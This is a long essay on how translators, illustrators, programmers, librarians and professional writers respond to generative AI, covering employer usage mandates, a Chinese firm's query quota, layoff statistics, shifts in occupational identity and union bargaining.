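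A January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, found that 36% of its translator members and 26% of its illustrator members had already lost work to generative AI. Translators were also much more likely than illustrators to have used it. One likely reason is that machine translation was part of their trade long before ChatGPT, and agencies already paid translators to correct machine drafts, a task known as post-editing.

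A freelancer can adopt AI and gain nothing from it, as can happen with post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft. Suppose a translator used to translate 2,000 words a day at 10 cents a word and earned $200. By post-editing, she can finish 5,000 words a day, but the agency now pays 4 cents a word, so she still earns $200. All the savings go to the agency or its clients. If she refuses to post-edit, she has to find clients who will pay the old rate.

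Illustrators have mostly not taken this route. Many of the visual artists whom Jiang and colleagues surveyed had lost income to generative AI, but most of them did not start using it. In the formula's terms, many may have a very high *c*, or see little to gain from a tool that their clients also have. Some specialise in work for people who want pictures made without AI, like the comics artist whose refusal to use it brought in clients. That market may be too small to support everyone who would prefer to work in it.

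Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied what happened when a large online image marketplace began to accept AI-generated pictures. The number of pictures for sale rose sharply, buyers gained from the wider choice, and sellers who did not use AI fared worse than those who did. The study is good evidence that AI-made goods can crowd out other goods, but weaker evidence of how individual artists felt, because a seller who left the non-AI group may have adopted AI, moved to another site or stopped selling pictures.

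The evidence suggests that freelancers as a whole have responded in all three ways. Many translators adopted AI, at least some artists specialised, and others left their profession. Leaving is the hardest response to measure because surveys of working professionals omit people who have left. If those who refused to use AI leave, the survey results can make it look as if they changed their minds.

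### Telling persuasion from defeat

Some workers use AI because they think it is a better way to do the job, while others use it because they think they would lose too much to rivals by abstaining. Usage figures alone don't show which reason a worker has.

Based on the payoff table, a survey could ask workers whether they would rather that everyone in their field used AI or that nobody did. A persuaded worker should choose everyone, while Ana should choose nobody, even though she uses AI. The answers would be more convincing if they had consequences, for example if respondents could vote on a rule that would bind both them and their rivals. Asking "would you like to stop using AI?" would not work, because Ana would say no as long as Ben kept using it.

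Researchers could also look for cases where competition eases. Suppose one research funder starts judging applicants on their best three papers while another continues to count them all. If applicants to the first cut back on AI and the others do not, competition over output had been driving some of their use. If both groups carry on as before, persuasion becomes a more likely explanation, although habit could have the same effect. Comparing tenured professors with postdocs is easier but less reliable, because professors are older, were trained without AI and still compete for credit.

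Whether people use AI when nobody is competing with them is also evidence of whether they have been persuaded. An illustrator who uses an image generator for clients but draws her own pictures by hand has probably not been persuaded, at least about the part of drawing she enjoys. The timing of first use is weaker evidence, because someone who starts in the month after losing a client may seem to have given in to pressure but then discover that she likes the tool.

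Professionals can have mixed feelings about AI even without an obvious rival. Claude took half an hour to solve a problem that had stumped Miek Messerschmidt of the University of the Witwatersrand, and he told Coda Story that he felt both relieved and disconcerted. To find out which feeling lasted, researchers would have to ask people like him again after some months of use, and also trace those who had left the field.

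## Employer mandates, usage targets and layoffs

A mathematician who fears losing a job to a faster rival still decides for herself whether to use AI, but employees often have less choice because their employer can impose a usage mandate. This is a requirement that staff use AI, often with a measured target. Employers can also take other measures. From weakest to strongest, they can provide tools and training, encourage people to use them, publish figures on who uses AI most, count AI use in performance reviews, and dismiss people who don't use it.

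### From training to dismissal

Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?* describes a study of two divisions of a law firm, which Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford and his colleagues observed for nearly two years. The divisions were almost identical in size, type of law, pay and promotion, and both had a licence for the same AI program, which helps draft contracts. One manager presented it to the paralegals as a way to work faster. The other asked her paralegals which tasks bored them most and what they had always wanted to do but never had time for. Her division also got much more support, with training, weekly lunches for sharing tips, and time each week to experiment. Its paralegals used the program 58% more than those in the other division and began to use it for legal research too.

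Because there were only two divisions, some of the difference may come from their managers. The questions, training and free time also came together, so nobody can tell which mattered most. Karunakaran thinks employees would have dismissed the talk of better jobs as empty if the firm had not backed it with time and money.

Employers' encouragement to use AI can be mild or close to an order. In April 2025 Shopify, which makes software for online shops, made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of how far company leaders now go to promote AI use.

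The broadest evidence on employer encouragement comes from Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to employment records. The workers came from 11 occupations in which AI chatbots could do a good part of the work. Most employers encouraged staff to use chatbots, many had set up their own models, and training was common. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that these efforts raised adoption and narrowed the gaps in use between demographic groups.

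Employers may also encourage chatbots most where the tools are useful anyway, which would make encouragement look more effective than it is. The narrower gaps are harder to explain this way, unless nearly everyone at such workplaces was already using a chatbot. Employers can also limit use. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), many non-users in the Danish research named employers' restrictions and a need for training as barriers. These people were not refusing AI, and a change of policy might be enough for them to start using it.

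Some employers go further and measure how much their staff use AI, often by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes and that AI companies charge for. At Meta, staff built a leaderboard that ranked employees by the tokens they used, and programmers began wasting tokens to climb it. The leaderboard came down after two days, but the company kept counting tokens, according to Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. The machine operators Burawoy studied also turned their quotas into a game, but they had to make usable parts to win it.

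Some employers consider workers' AI use when deciding promotions or performance ratings. The consulting firm Accenture tied eligibility for promotion to AI use, the Financial Times reported in February 2026. Huxiu describes an internet company in Shenzhen that expects AI to generate more than 80% of each programmer's code and lowers the quarterly rating of those who fall short. Programmers there post screenshots in a group chat every day to complain that the system has counted their AI-generated code as handwritten.

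The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase went furthest. In 2025 it dismissed engineers who had not adopted its AI coding tools.

Training makes a tool more useful to workers, while a usage target gives them a reason to use it just to raise their usage count, even when it doesn't help them.

### A company that required 200 queries a month

The best evidence on how staff respond to a usage target comes from a large medical-device company in China. For *When Less Is More* (2026), Gong, Hou and colleagues obtained the text and time of every query that employees sent to the company's internal AI assistant.

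On 1 March 2025, the company opened the assistant to about 5,000 employees in sales, research and development, technical support and administration. Only some of them belong to the professions that have argued most about AI. The assistant could search technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes, instead of 40 to 60. Even so, only 14.8% of employees sent it a query in the first month.

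On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all employees to send the assistant at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target once got a formal warning, and those who missed it repeatedly faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. By the end of April, 46% of employees had tried the assistant, and by the end of June 59.1% had.

The order applied to every branch at once, so there was no comparison group. In the month after the order, 31% of the workforce used the assistant for the first time, twice as many as in the month before. Some employees would surely have tried it anyway, but it is hard to see what else could have caused the rise.

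Three months after use became compulsory, about two-fifths of employees had still never used the assistant. The logs do not record why. Some employees may have refused, and some local human resources offices may not have enforced the rule.

Twelve percent of the assistant's active users sent exactly 200 queries in a month, and 95% sent no more than 220. Economists call such an unusual concentration of cases at a threshold "bunching". If employees had used the assistant only when it helped them, their totals would have varied more, and few would have stopped at exactly 200. They also sent more queries late in the month, with each of the last few workdays accounting for 7% to 8% of the month's total, compared with about 3% for each workday in the first half.

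A rough calculation shows why people might fill a quota with junk queries. The fine implies average pay of about 10,000 yuan a month, or roughly 60 yuan an hour. Suppose an employee has 60 real questions in a month and needs 20 seconds to type each of the 140 others she needs to meet the quota. The extra queries take 47 minutes, which is less than 50 yuan of her time, and she avoids a 200-yuan fine.

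Bunching shows that employees aimed at the target, but not whether their queries were useful, so Gong and colleagues examined the text of the queries. They counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched one the same employee had already sent that month, and they used a language model to classify each query as work-related or not. The model's classifications agreed well with those of human readers on a sample of 1,000 queries. By these tests, 31% of queries were repeated, personal or off-task.

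The true share of filler was probably higher, because an employee could pass both tests by rewording an old question or asking a work question she could already answer. Some people repeat a question in the hope of a better answer, but repeats clustered near the deadline and became less common when the company lowered the target.

### What happened when the company halved the target

Branches told headquarters that staff found the 200-query target time-consuming and hard to reach. In July 2025 headquarters cut the target to 100, without looking at what people were asking. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice. Some branches treated the memo as a new rule, while others waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the analysis, 19 switched to the new target in July and eight more over the next five months. The other 15 still enforced the old target at the end of the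 year.

This muddle allowed Gong and colleagues to estimate the effect of the lower target by comparing branches that had switched to it with branches that still had the old one. Suppose one branch switches in July and its average falls from 110 queries per employee to 75. Another branch keeps the old target, and its average falls from 100 to 95, perhaps because people are on holiday. The first branch would probably have lost about 5 queries too, so the estimated effect of the lower target is a drop of 30 queries, not 35. The study repeats this comparison across all branches and months, and compares each employee with her own earlier record.

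The method assumes that, without the lower target, AI use would have changed in the same way in the branches that switched as in the others. Several checks support this. Before the switch, use followed similar trends in both groups, and neither the make-up of a branch's staff nor its earlier AI use predicted when it would switch. Many employees in branches with the old target kept sending about 200 queries, so news of the lower target evidently did not change their behavior.

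The lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per employee per month, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for 26 of the 29. Simple averages under the two targets also suggest that people were padding their counts less:

| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active users who sent exactly the target number | 12% | 11% |
| Active users who exceeded the target by more than 10% | 5% | 25% |
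| Queries that were repeated, personal or off-task | 31% | 18% |

The middle row suggests that a good number of employees had a use for the assistant beyond what the company demanded. It does not mean that people became keener, because somebody with 150 real questions a month would miss the higher target and exceed the lower one without changing her behaviour.

Useful queries fell by about three per employee, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 12 to a gain of about six. Employees had been sending roughly 50 to 60 useful queries a month, so a loss of a fifth is possible. However, queries with the highest score for relevance to work rose by more than 11.

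Sales rose as AI use fell. The researchers could see individual results only for sales employees, a group of more than 500. Their monthly sales were 7% higher under the lower target, with a margin of error from about 1% to 13%. These employees worked in only eight branches, but the result held when the researchers left out any one of them.

The 7% is surprisingly large if the only gain was saved time. At two minutes each, 26 filler queries take less than an hour a month, about half a per cent of working time. The estimate may be too high, or the quota may have done harm beyond the lost time, for instance by distracting sales staff in the last days of the month. Gong and colleagues could not separate these explanations. They also caution that a lower target is not always better, since one that is too low might not get anybody started.

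### A target for output

A software company studied by He and colleagues set a target for output rather than AI use. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within a year by adopting AI. The measure was each engineer's number of accepted pull requests per month, so sending junk prompts to a chatbot would not have helped anyone reach the target.

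The company reached its target only in the tenth month. He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

Output hardly changed when the email went out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when she started using AI, and rose further as she used it more. These estimates come from another staggered comparison, which compares the change in each developer's output after she started with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. The researchers' main estimate is that a developer's own use of AI made her output 1.46 times as high. The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time. Better models, automated code review or something unrelated to AI could have caused it.

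This comparison is weaker than the one at the medical-device company, where local offices decided when the target changed. Here the developers decided when to start using AI and, as at Microsoft, a developer may start just as a busy project begins. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but people with a lot of code to write also have more occasions to use AI.

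It is also unclear how much the email prompted developers to start using AI. Most took up Claude Code in the months that followed, and He and colleagues regard the mandate as the catalyst. But the company introduced Claude Code at about the same time, with no limit on spending, and a good new tool might have spread through an enthusiastic company without any target. After February 2026, only 36 developers in the sample worked without AI.

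Engineers do not appear to have gamed this target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61 and the share with ten lines or fewer fell. Developers worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't establish that the extra code was worth having, and AI can easily write 61 lines where a person would write 35.

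The target also did not account for the work of reviewing code. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the checking. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is reassuring about sudden failures but is little evidence of whether the code will be hard to maintain in three years. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer.

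### Layoffs among people who rarely use AI

Coinbase dismissed workers for not using AI. In June 2026, a Gallup finding seemed to suggest that something similar was happening across the technology industry. Technology workers in Gallup's February survey who used AI less than once a month had an 18% predicted probability of a layoff, compared with 6% for those who used it at least monthly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026).

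Gallup did not ask employers why they had chosen certain people, and there are several explanations besides punishment:

- Companies may have cut jobs in which AI was of little use, such as some hardware or support roles.
- Workers who were struggling or had lost interest in their job may have been less likely to try new tools, and also more likely to lose the job.
- A company short of money may buy fewer AI tools and lay off more people.
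- Laid-off workers had to recall how often they used AI in a job they had left, in some cases more than a year earlier, when fewer people used it. Employed workers described what they were doing now.
- AI users may find new jobs faster. Gallup counted people who were still out of work, so anyone who had already found another job counted as employed.

The last of these could produce a large gap by itself. Suppose that employers lay off 10 of 100 AI users and 10 of 100 non-users. If six of the users and two of the non-users find work before the survey, Gallup finds four laid-off users and eight laid-off non-users. Non-users would then appear twice as likely to be laid off, even though employers laid off both groups at the same rate.

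Gallup's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, by James and Pendell, reports that across the whole workforce, 62% of laid-off workers and 50% of employed workers used AI once a year or less. It mentions adjustments to this comparison for age, education, type of industry and time since the layoff, but does not specify which adjustments apply to the figures for technology workers. None of these four adjustments would account for a worker's role or performance, or for the employer's finances. James and Pendell acknowledge that skills, type of role or factors they did not measure could explain the gap.

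The sample of laid-off technology workers is also small. The survey included 660 people who reported being unemployed. Even if all of them had been laid off, the 13% who came from technology would be only about 86 people.

When Gallup asked laid-off workers for the main reason in their own words, 1% named AI or automation. Workers dismissed for refusing to use AI would probably know it, so this counts against widespread punishment, though an employer can also call such a dismissal a restructuring. A programmer who reads that non-users face three times the risk of being laid off may still start using AI because of it, even if the risk isn't real.

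### The backlash of 2026

By autumn 2026, some managers and management researchers were also complaining about mandates. In early November, the Washington Post reported that some employers required staff to use a set number of tokens or spend a set amount of time on AI platforms. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes the article at length. Karunakaran told the Post that people can use many tokens without creating much value. In his view, mandates may raise productivity at first, but employees later feel devalued and look for mindless ways to meet the requirement. He would prefer companies to encourage staff to experiment and share what worked.

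Token counts are even easier to inflate than query counts, because an employee can leave an agent running on a pointless task. By April the technology industry was calling this "tokenmaxxing". Using AI can also cost workers money. Huxiu cites an interview with a programmer at a small Chinese company who spent wages on tokens and still had as much work as before. Heavy use of the leading Chinese models costs about 500 to 1,000 yuan a month.

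Mandates also encourage people to exaggerate. Hale reported that some lie about how much AI has helped them, and *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) describes others who overstate their AI skills because they fear losing their jobs. Huxiu describes the opposite of hidden use, where staff have to pass off plans they wrote themselves as AI-generated to get them approved.

A survey of 2,037 US workers for WalkMe, which sells software to help companies adopt new tools, points the other way. In 2025, 45.2% admitted pretending to know about AI in a meeting, compared with 28.3% a year later, according to Fortune (2026). People may have less need to pretend now that more of them use AI. But even if fewer workers pretend in meetings, more could start telling their managers that AI saved three hours when it saved none.

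Exaggeration may also increase the pressure. CIO Dive reports that more than half of workers in the same survey said AI had led their manager or team to expect more output in the same time. A manager who hears from everyone that AI has halved their work will reasonably assign them more. An employee who truthfully reports no gain then looks slow, so she has a reason to exaggerate too.

Other managers are tired of AI-written text. Tangermann describes a chief executive who threatened to fire the next person to send an unedited ChatGPT message, a year after Coinbase had fired people for not using AI. An employer may, without contradiction, want staff to use AI and to read what it writes. But token counts rise just as much when staff use AI carelessly, and supervisors already distrust reports written with it.

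It is hard to say how far the backlash has gone, because most of the evidence is about individual companies or comes from anonymous employees, and nobody seems to have counted how many employers have dropped their targets. Meta's leaderboard is gone, but the company kept the data. The medical-device company halved its quota, but many of its branches did not.

### Whether mandates change minds

An order can get people to open a tool. More than 2,000 employees of the medical-device company tried the assistant for the first time in the three months after the order. Some of them went on to do useful work with it, and employees at the software company seem to have done a good deal of useful work with theirs over the next ten months. It is unknown whether any of these people came to approve of AI, because both studies relied on work records and included no questions about opinion.

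Before observing the paralegals, Karunakaran and his colleagues interviewed 184 employees of the law firm, an advertising agency and an IT services company. Those whose employer required them to use AI felt that their work had lost its meaning, which made them less willing to learn new skills. One expected anything they learned to be out of date within a month. The interviews cannot establish that the requirement caused these feelings, because a tool that takes over the interesting tasks may have the same effect on people who chose to use it.

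An employer that measures only how much employees use AI can miss opposition and even sabotage. Huxiu quotes an employee who used AI as instructed but deliberately left its mistakes uncorrected, for fear of losing the job once AI had learned to do it. The company's records would still count this employee as an AI user.

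## How professions redefine their work to make room for the tool

An employer can order a programmer to use a coding agent, but cannot make her believe that directing one is a programmer's job. Her beliefs about what programmers do are part of her occupational identity, the answers that members of an occupation share to the questions "who are we?" and "what do we do?" The two answers normally support each other. Someone who writes code all day thinks of herself as someone who writes code, and takes pride in doing it well. When an agent writes the code, her answer to "what do we do?" is no longer true, which puts her answer to "who are we?" in doubt.

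Members of an occupation can ease this conflict by redefining the core of their job as something the tool does not do. An illustrator might decide that her real work is choosing what a picture should show, and that drawing was only the means. If her colleagues agree, she and they can still consider her an illustrator when she uses an image generator. This could weaken her objection that AI takes away the part of the work she values, even if the generator never improves, but it would not change her objections about consent or pay.

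### How librarians came to terms with internet search

The fullest record of such a change covers librarians. Andrew Nelson, a management professor, and Jennifer Irwin, a former librarian who became a business professor, analysed 199 articles about the internet from 22 years of journals written by and for US librarians. As the University of Oregon's *Internet search engines drove U.S. librarians to redefine themselves* (2013) recounts, librarians adopted the internet quickly but at first dismissed search engines, which did work they considered central to their field. Their response went through four stages:

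1. They described search engines as a niche technology that would not spread, and stressed that librarians gave better answers.
2. They accepted search engines for simple questions, but presented themselves as the people to guide patrons through harder ones and interpret the results.
3. They taught and promoted search, and offered their expertise to the companies that made the search engines.
4. They helped to develop scholarly search engines, such as Google Scholar, and others tied to library collections.

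The University of Oregon's accounts of the third stage differ slightly. *Learning to Love the Internet* describes some librarians working with search firms, but in the earlier account the companies chose to go their own way. By the end, librarians no longer saw themselves as the people with the best answer. They had become interpreters and connectors who pointed patrons to material worth considering.

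In the second stage, librarians kept their old identity by giving up the easy questions. They changed that identity only after they had worked with the technology for years. A manager who announces a new vision of the job on the day the software arrives might hope the identity will change first.

Nelson and Irwin were struck by how badly librarians had misjudged internet search at first. Their abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *The Librarian/Internet-Search Relationship*, calls it a "paradox of expertise" that people who saw themselves as masters of information failed to innovate with one of the most important information technologies in history. Librarians had the technical skill. Irwin noted that many had been building online databases of their collections, with search functions much like those that search engine developers were aiming for.

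Nelson and Irwin argue that an occupation's identity shapes how its members interpret a technology. A librarian who sees the job as finding the best answer may think a search engine does it badly, because it returns a long list of results of mixed quality. A patron who just wants a train time may find the same list useful. The mathematicians who considered their subject safe in early 2026 may have made a similar mistake by asking whether AI had original ideas when it could already prove theorems without them.

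Search engines in the early 1990s were poor, and librarians who dismissed them may have been right about the ones they had tried, but they misjudged how much search engines would improve. A programmer who rejected coding agents in the spring of 2025 was in much the same position.

The study is also biased towards success. Librarians who lost their posts or never accepted search probably wrote few articles about it, so the four stages describe the profession's public discussion better than they describe individual librarians. The study also covers a profession that survived, while the university lists others that found no room to adapt and disappeared, such as lift operators and lamplighters.

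Even the librarians' settlement was less secure than it looked in 2013, because librarians had claimed complex searches as their own work but did not control the tools they used for them. *Search evolution for ease and speed* (2021), based on the experiences of 20 information professionals and graduate students, reports that the leading search engines had dropped features needed for complex searches in favour of quick answers to easy questions.

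### Programmers: from writing code to directing it

Armin Ronacher created Flask, a widely used framework for building websites. In June 2025 he announced that he now preferred acting as "an engineering lead to a virtual programmer intern" over typing code himself. In that post, which *A Year Of Vibes* (Ronacher, 2025) quotes, he wrote that he would not have believed this six months earlier.

By September, AI had written more than 90% of the code for one component at his new company. One of his examples shows what he still contributed. He asked an agent for a rate limiter, which restricts how many requests a user can send in a given time. It worked, but it stored its data badly and lacked jitter, the small random delays that stop many programs from retrying at the same instant. Someone who knows rate limiters can easily fix these flaws, but they are dangerous for someone who doesn't. Willison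 (2025) concluded that these tools let programmers "apply our expertise at a higher level".

Ronacher summed up the new job in December 2025, in a comment on the programmers' forum Lobsters that Willison reposted: "The puzzle is still there. What's gone is the labor." By labour he meant hitting keys, digging through logs and deciphering obscure permission errors, while the puzzle was the thinking, which in his view had always been the point.

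Other experienced programmers make a similar distinction. Obie Fernandez, whom Willison also quotes, thinks agents make room for people who care about the decisions around the code, but will seem irrelevant to people who most enjoy writing it. Kellan Elliott-McCrea, quoted in Willison (2026), writes that people of his age entered the field for the feeling of agency it gave them. He thinks people who entered because they liked coding can reasonably feel a real loss.

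The new identity suits programmers who always preferred making the decisions, because they keep their favourite part of the job and lose the chores. It suits those who loved writing code much less. They have to find something else to value, and senior colleagues may not comfort them by saying that writing code was never what mattered.

Programmers also disagree about how much to leave to AI agents. At the end of 2025 Ronacher still reviewed much of what his agents produced, while a growing number of people had, as he put it, completely given in to the machine. Some of them were quite successful, and he could not explain why. But he found their unreviewed contributions to open-source projects "quite rage-inducing", and he had tried to hold them off with guidelines and templates. For him, being a good programmer now depended more on checking the code than on writing it.

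### How the Danish developers coped

Ronacher runs his own company and can decide what his job is. The employees of the Danish software company that Alami and colleagues studied had less freedom. Nineteen of the 21 interviewees had worked in the industry for at least ten years, so they had formed their idea of the job long before AI could do any of it. The researchers grouped the interviewees' responses to the psychological burdens of adopting AI by whether people managed, mitigated or absorbed those burdens.

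Managing meant restoring control, which some engineers did by reading the AI's output line by line because they would be held accountable for it. One engineer, unsure what the rules allowed, removed much of the data before giving the tool a task and used it like a more advanced Google search.

Mitigating meant protecting skills or identity. A senior engineer told the researchers, "I code without AI often to maintain my skills". He was also one of three participants who had agents running multi-step tasks, so he wasn't refusing AI. Others came to see their job as delivering software rather than coding, the same kind of shift the librarians made. However, the person Alami and colleagues cite for this is a test engineer, who probably finds it easier to see the job that way than someone hired to write software would.

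The remaining response was to put up with what people could neither manage nor mitigate, which the researchers call "resigned adaptation". These employees kept using AI without a new understanding of their job to make up for what they had lost. Skilled workers can therefore adopt a tool without redefining their profession, and perhaps many do.

Resignation may also have lasted because people did not discuss it openly. An engineer who read the findings said that colleagues had talked about some of them in corridors and over lunch but had "never openly confronted them". An occupational identity is shared, so colleagues can hardly agree on a new one if they only grumble about losing the old one.

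### Writers who see AI as a rival, a collaborator or both

Professional writers can both fight AI and work with it. Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld surveyed 403 of them for *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) and measured the two attitudes separately. Writers with a collaborative orientation treat AI as a partner that improves their work, while those with a rivalrous orientation see it as an opponent to outdo. Rivalry is a form of resistance, but rivalrous writers respond to the threat by trying to do better rather than by avoiding AI.

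The survey also asked about job crafting, the changes workers make to their own jobs without being told to. A copywriter does *task* crafting when she lets AI draft product descriptions so that she can spend longer on interviews, and *relational* crafting when she seeks advice and support from other writers. *Cognitive* crafting, the type closest to the subject of this section, means changing how she thinks about her role, for example by deciding that her real skill is getting people to talk.

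Varanasi and colleagues expected rivals to do more cognitive crafting, because somebody who feels threatened has more reason to work out what makes her different from the machine. The clearest patterns, however, concerned what writers did:

| | Stronger rivalry | Stronger collaboration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main change to the job | More reliance on other people | More reorganising of tasks |
| Upkeep of writing skills | More | Patterns that point to long-term decline |
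| Productivity and satisfaction | Lower satisfaction and more strain | Higher productivity and satisfaction |

To see how the two attitudes work together, the researchers used response surface analysis, which fits a curved surface to the data. With *R* for rivalry and *C* for collaboration, the usual form is

outcome = *b*₀ + *b*₁*R* + *b*₂*C* + *b*₃*R*² + *b*₄*RC* + *b*₅*C*².

The term *b*₄*RC* matters most here. If *b*₄ is positive, rivalry is associated with a better outcome among writers who also collaborate a lot than among those who do not. The researchers then checked the pattern by dividing writers into four groups, based on whether they were high or low in rivalry and in collaboration.

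Writers who scored high on both collaboration and rivalry with AI reported high levels of job crafting, skill upkeep and productivity. The only drawback was that they were less satisfied than writers who collaborated without feeling any rivalry. It seems possible to use AI heavily and still treat it as a rival, and writers who do so may maintain their craft better than those who don't see it that way.

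Varanasi and colleagues recommend designing tools with more friction to encourage some rivalry, but a one-time survey of self-reports is weak support for that recommendation. Ambitious writers may simply practise more, try more tools and compete with whatever is around. The researchers also did not test anyone's writing. They asked about practice because people may not notice their own skills fading, then inferred the decline among collaborators from their habits. Following the same writers for two years, and testing their writing at the start and end, would give more convincing evidence.

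### Can a profession keep up?

Nelson and Irwin's articles span 22 years. If careers last 40 years and hiring is steady, more than half of a profession retires in that time, so librarians could change their shared identity partly by recruiting people who had grown up with search. The same programmers have had to make every adjustment, without help from new recruits. Ronacher announced his new role and was doubting it within a year.

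Ronacher's doubts began with what he calls loops. Ordinarily, an agent stops at some point and the programmer decides whether the work is finished. A loop is a program that takes over this decision. It checks the result, often with another model, and then sends the agent back to work, starts a new one or accepts the result. In *The Coming Loop* (2026), Ronacher writes that he is not sure what his role even is in such a system. The table lists the tasks that programmers have treated as the core of the job and what AI now does in each.

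| Core of the job | What AI now does |
| --- | --- |
| Writing code | Agents write most or all of it for many programmers |
| Directing the agent | Loops choose the next step and start further agents |
| Deciding whether work is finished | A second model often acts as judge |
| Reviewing code | Automated reviewers do much of the checking at some companies |

Librarians faced nothing quite like this. Search engines got better at answering questions, but for two decades they did not interview patrons or teach classes, so the interpreter's role lasted long enough to build a career on. One of the Danish engineers asked how he could establish a consistent workflow "in this volatility", and establishing a professional identity must be harder still.

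AI has not taken over these tasks completely. Ronacher had little success with loops for code he cared about. In his experience, they add many small defensive fixes where a good engineer would redesign the system so that the error could not occur. They worked very well for translating programs into another language, testing ways to make code faster and scanning for security holes. Most of these jobs transform existing code or produce output nobody needs to keep. This evidence suggests that programmers still have the puzzle to solve when software has to last.

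An experiment Ronacher ran in September 2026 shows how hard it may be for programmers to fall back on checking the tool's work. In *Astra for Coding* (2026), he describes letting OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra work unattended for 35 hours on a modified version of the Python programming language. The run cost around $1,200 and added about 75,000 lines of code, but produced nothing he considered valuable. The result may suggest that programmers' judgement matters as much as ever, but someone has to read the code to exercise that judgement. Glyph argues in *What Is Code Review For?* that people are bad at catching bugs by reading code and cannot concentrate on more than about 400 lines at a time. At that rate, reading Astra's output would take nearly 190 sittings.

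Ronacher also suggested that much of the code, though bad by his standards, might be fine for a project that only agents ever need to understand. Such a project would not need a programmer to understand the code, even if that is how she defines her role.

Programmers cannot simply decline to go further, either. Attackers can run loops against any program, however carefully people wrote it, and the maintainers of open-source projects already receive more AI-generated security reports than they can handle. Ronacher expects maintainers will need loops of their own, at least to sort the reports. He has no doubt that this is the future, although he resents it.

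Ronacher has also revised his account of the work he was glad to lose. In July 2026 he wrote, in a passage quoted by Willison, that programmers used to have to read each other's code and ask each other questions before changing it. He said much of that slowness was waste, but some of it helped programmers pass on their understanding to each other. By August, in *Anger, Anxiety and Agency* (2026), he no longer knew what it would mean to be a programmer. Some days he found this liberating, and other days he woke up feeling that the ground was crumbling beneath him.

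### Adjustment or justification?

A programmer who says her job was always about solving problems may have worked out what she values and arranged her work around it. Or she may have had no choice about the tool and be telling a story that makes the change easier to bear. She would say the same thing in either case, so distinguishing them requires other evidence.

Professionals' claims about their own past are the weakest evidence. In December 2025 Ronacher said that he had never enjoyed hitting keys. Yet in June he had written that six months earlier he would not have believed he could prefer directing an agent over typing. Both statements can be true, because he may have disliked typing and expected supervising an agent to be worse. But anyone who read only the December statement would think the change had been easier to predict than it was.

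A librarian's reply to Nelson and Irwin raises the same difficulty. In *Defining ourselves within the profession*, mkahn4 (2013), a blogger with decades in the field, wrote that librarians had always defined themselves as people who help others find information. Nelson and Irwin had found a real change, from giving the answer to guiding the search, but this definition covers both. It is broad enough to survive almost any technology, so it reveals little about what librarians had to give up.

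Thorsten Ball's account is more persuasive because he admits that he changed. In *Joy & Curiosity #68*, he writes that for more than 15 years he thought he loved typing out code, but in 2025 he found that it frustrated him, much like filling in a printed form by hand. This could still be rationalisation, but people who rationalise usually change their account of the past to fit their present views, and Ball did not.

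Sacrifices are better evidence that people aren't just trying to feel better about a change. The Danish engineer who coded by hand gave up speed to keep a skill, and librarians put years of work into building scholarly search tools. It also matters whether people were free to choose. Ronacher owns his company and Ball was frustrated with his own typing, so neither seems to be justifying an order from above. Competition may still have pushed them, as Ronacher says it will push everyone towards loops.

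One reason to think that professionals redefine their work to justify using AI is that the Danish company measured its employees' progress with it, and a test manager there was sure that fear motivated everybody to use it. If employees under this pressure begin to describe themselves as people who deliver software, the pressure came before the new description. The description could still be true. People often find that they like a job they did not choose, and a description that began as a consolation can become true once someone has arranged her work around it.

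Plenty of programmers fit neither reading, because they accept the tool without claiming that the change is good. Nolan Lawson changed his mind about what AI could do for programming, but he wrote that he "frankly didn't want to end up in this future" (quoted by Ball in *joy and curiosity 72*). In *Notes from the AI Coding Transition*, Schwartz collected the essays by other programmers that had spoken to him most, and introduced them by describing his own awe and grief, and a sense of understanding less while shipping more. His selection is too personal to show how common such feelings are, but it makes it hard to argue that programmers in general have persuaded themselves to be content.

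A new professional identity also needs support from employers and clients. The paralegals who began to use AI for legal research got time and training from their firm. A translator who corrects machine drafts may believe that her judgement is now the valuable part of her work, but she may be unable to make a living from it if clients will not pay for it.

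## Unions, professional rules and lasting refusal

A translator needs more than belief in the value of her judgement to raise its price, and workers who bargain together have a better chance. American screenwriters, actors and journalists have all won contract terms on generative AI since 2023, though none of these contracts bans it. Programmers and mathematicians rarely have a union to bargain for them, but some have set rules on what use of AI they will accept in their projects, conferences and papers. In other occupations, opposition has lasted or grown even as the tools improved.

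### The screenwriters' contract of 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, went on strike in May 2023. It had proposed banning the use of AI to write or rewrite its members' work. According to VICE's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over*, the studios rejected this and offered annual meetings about technology instead. The deal that ended the strike in September let studios use AI but made it much less useful for cutting writers' pay.

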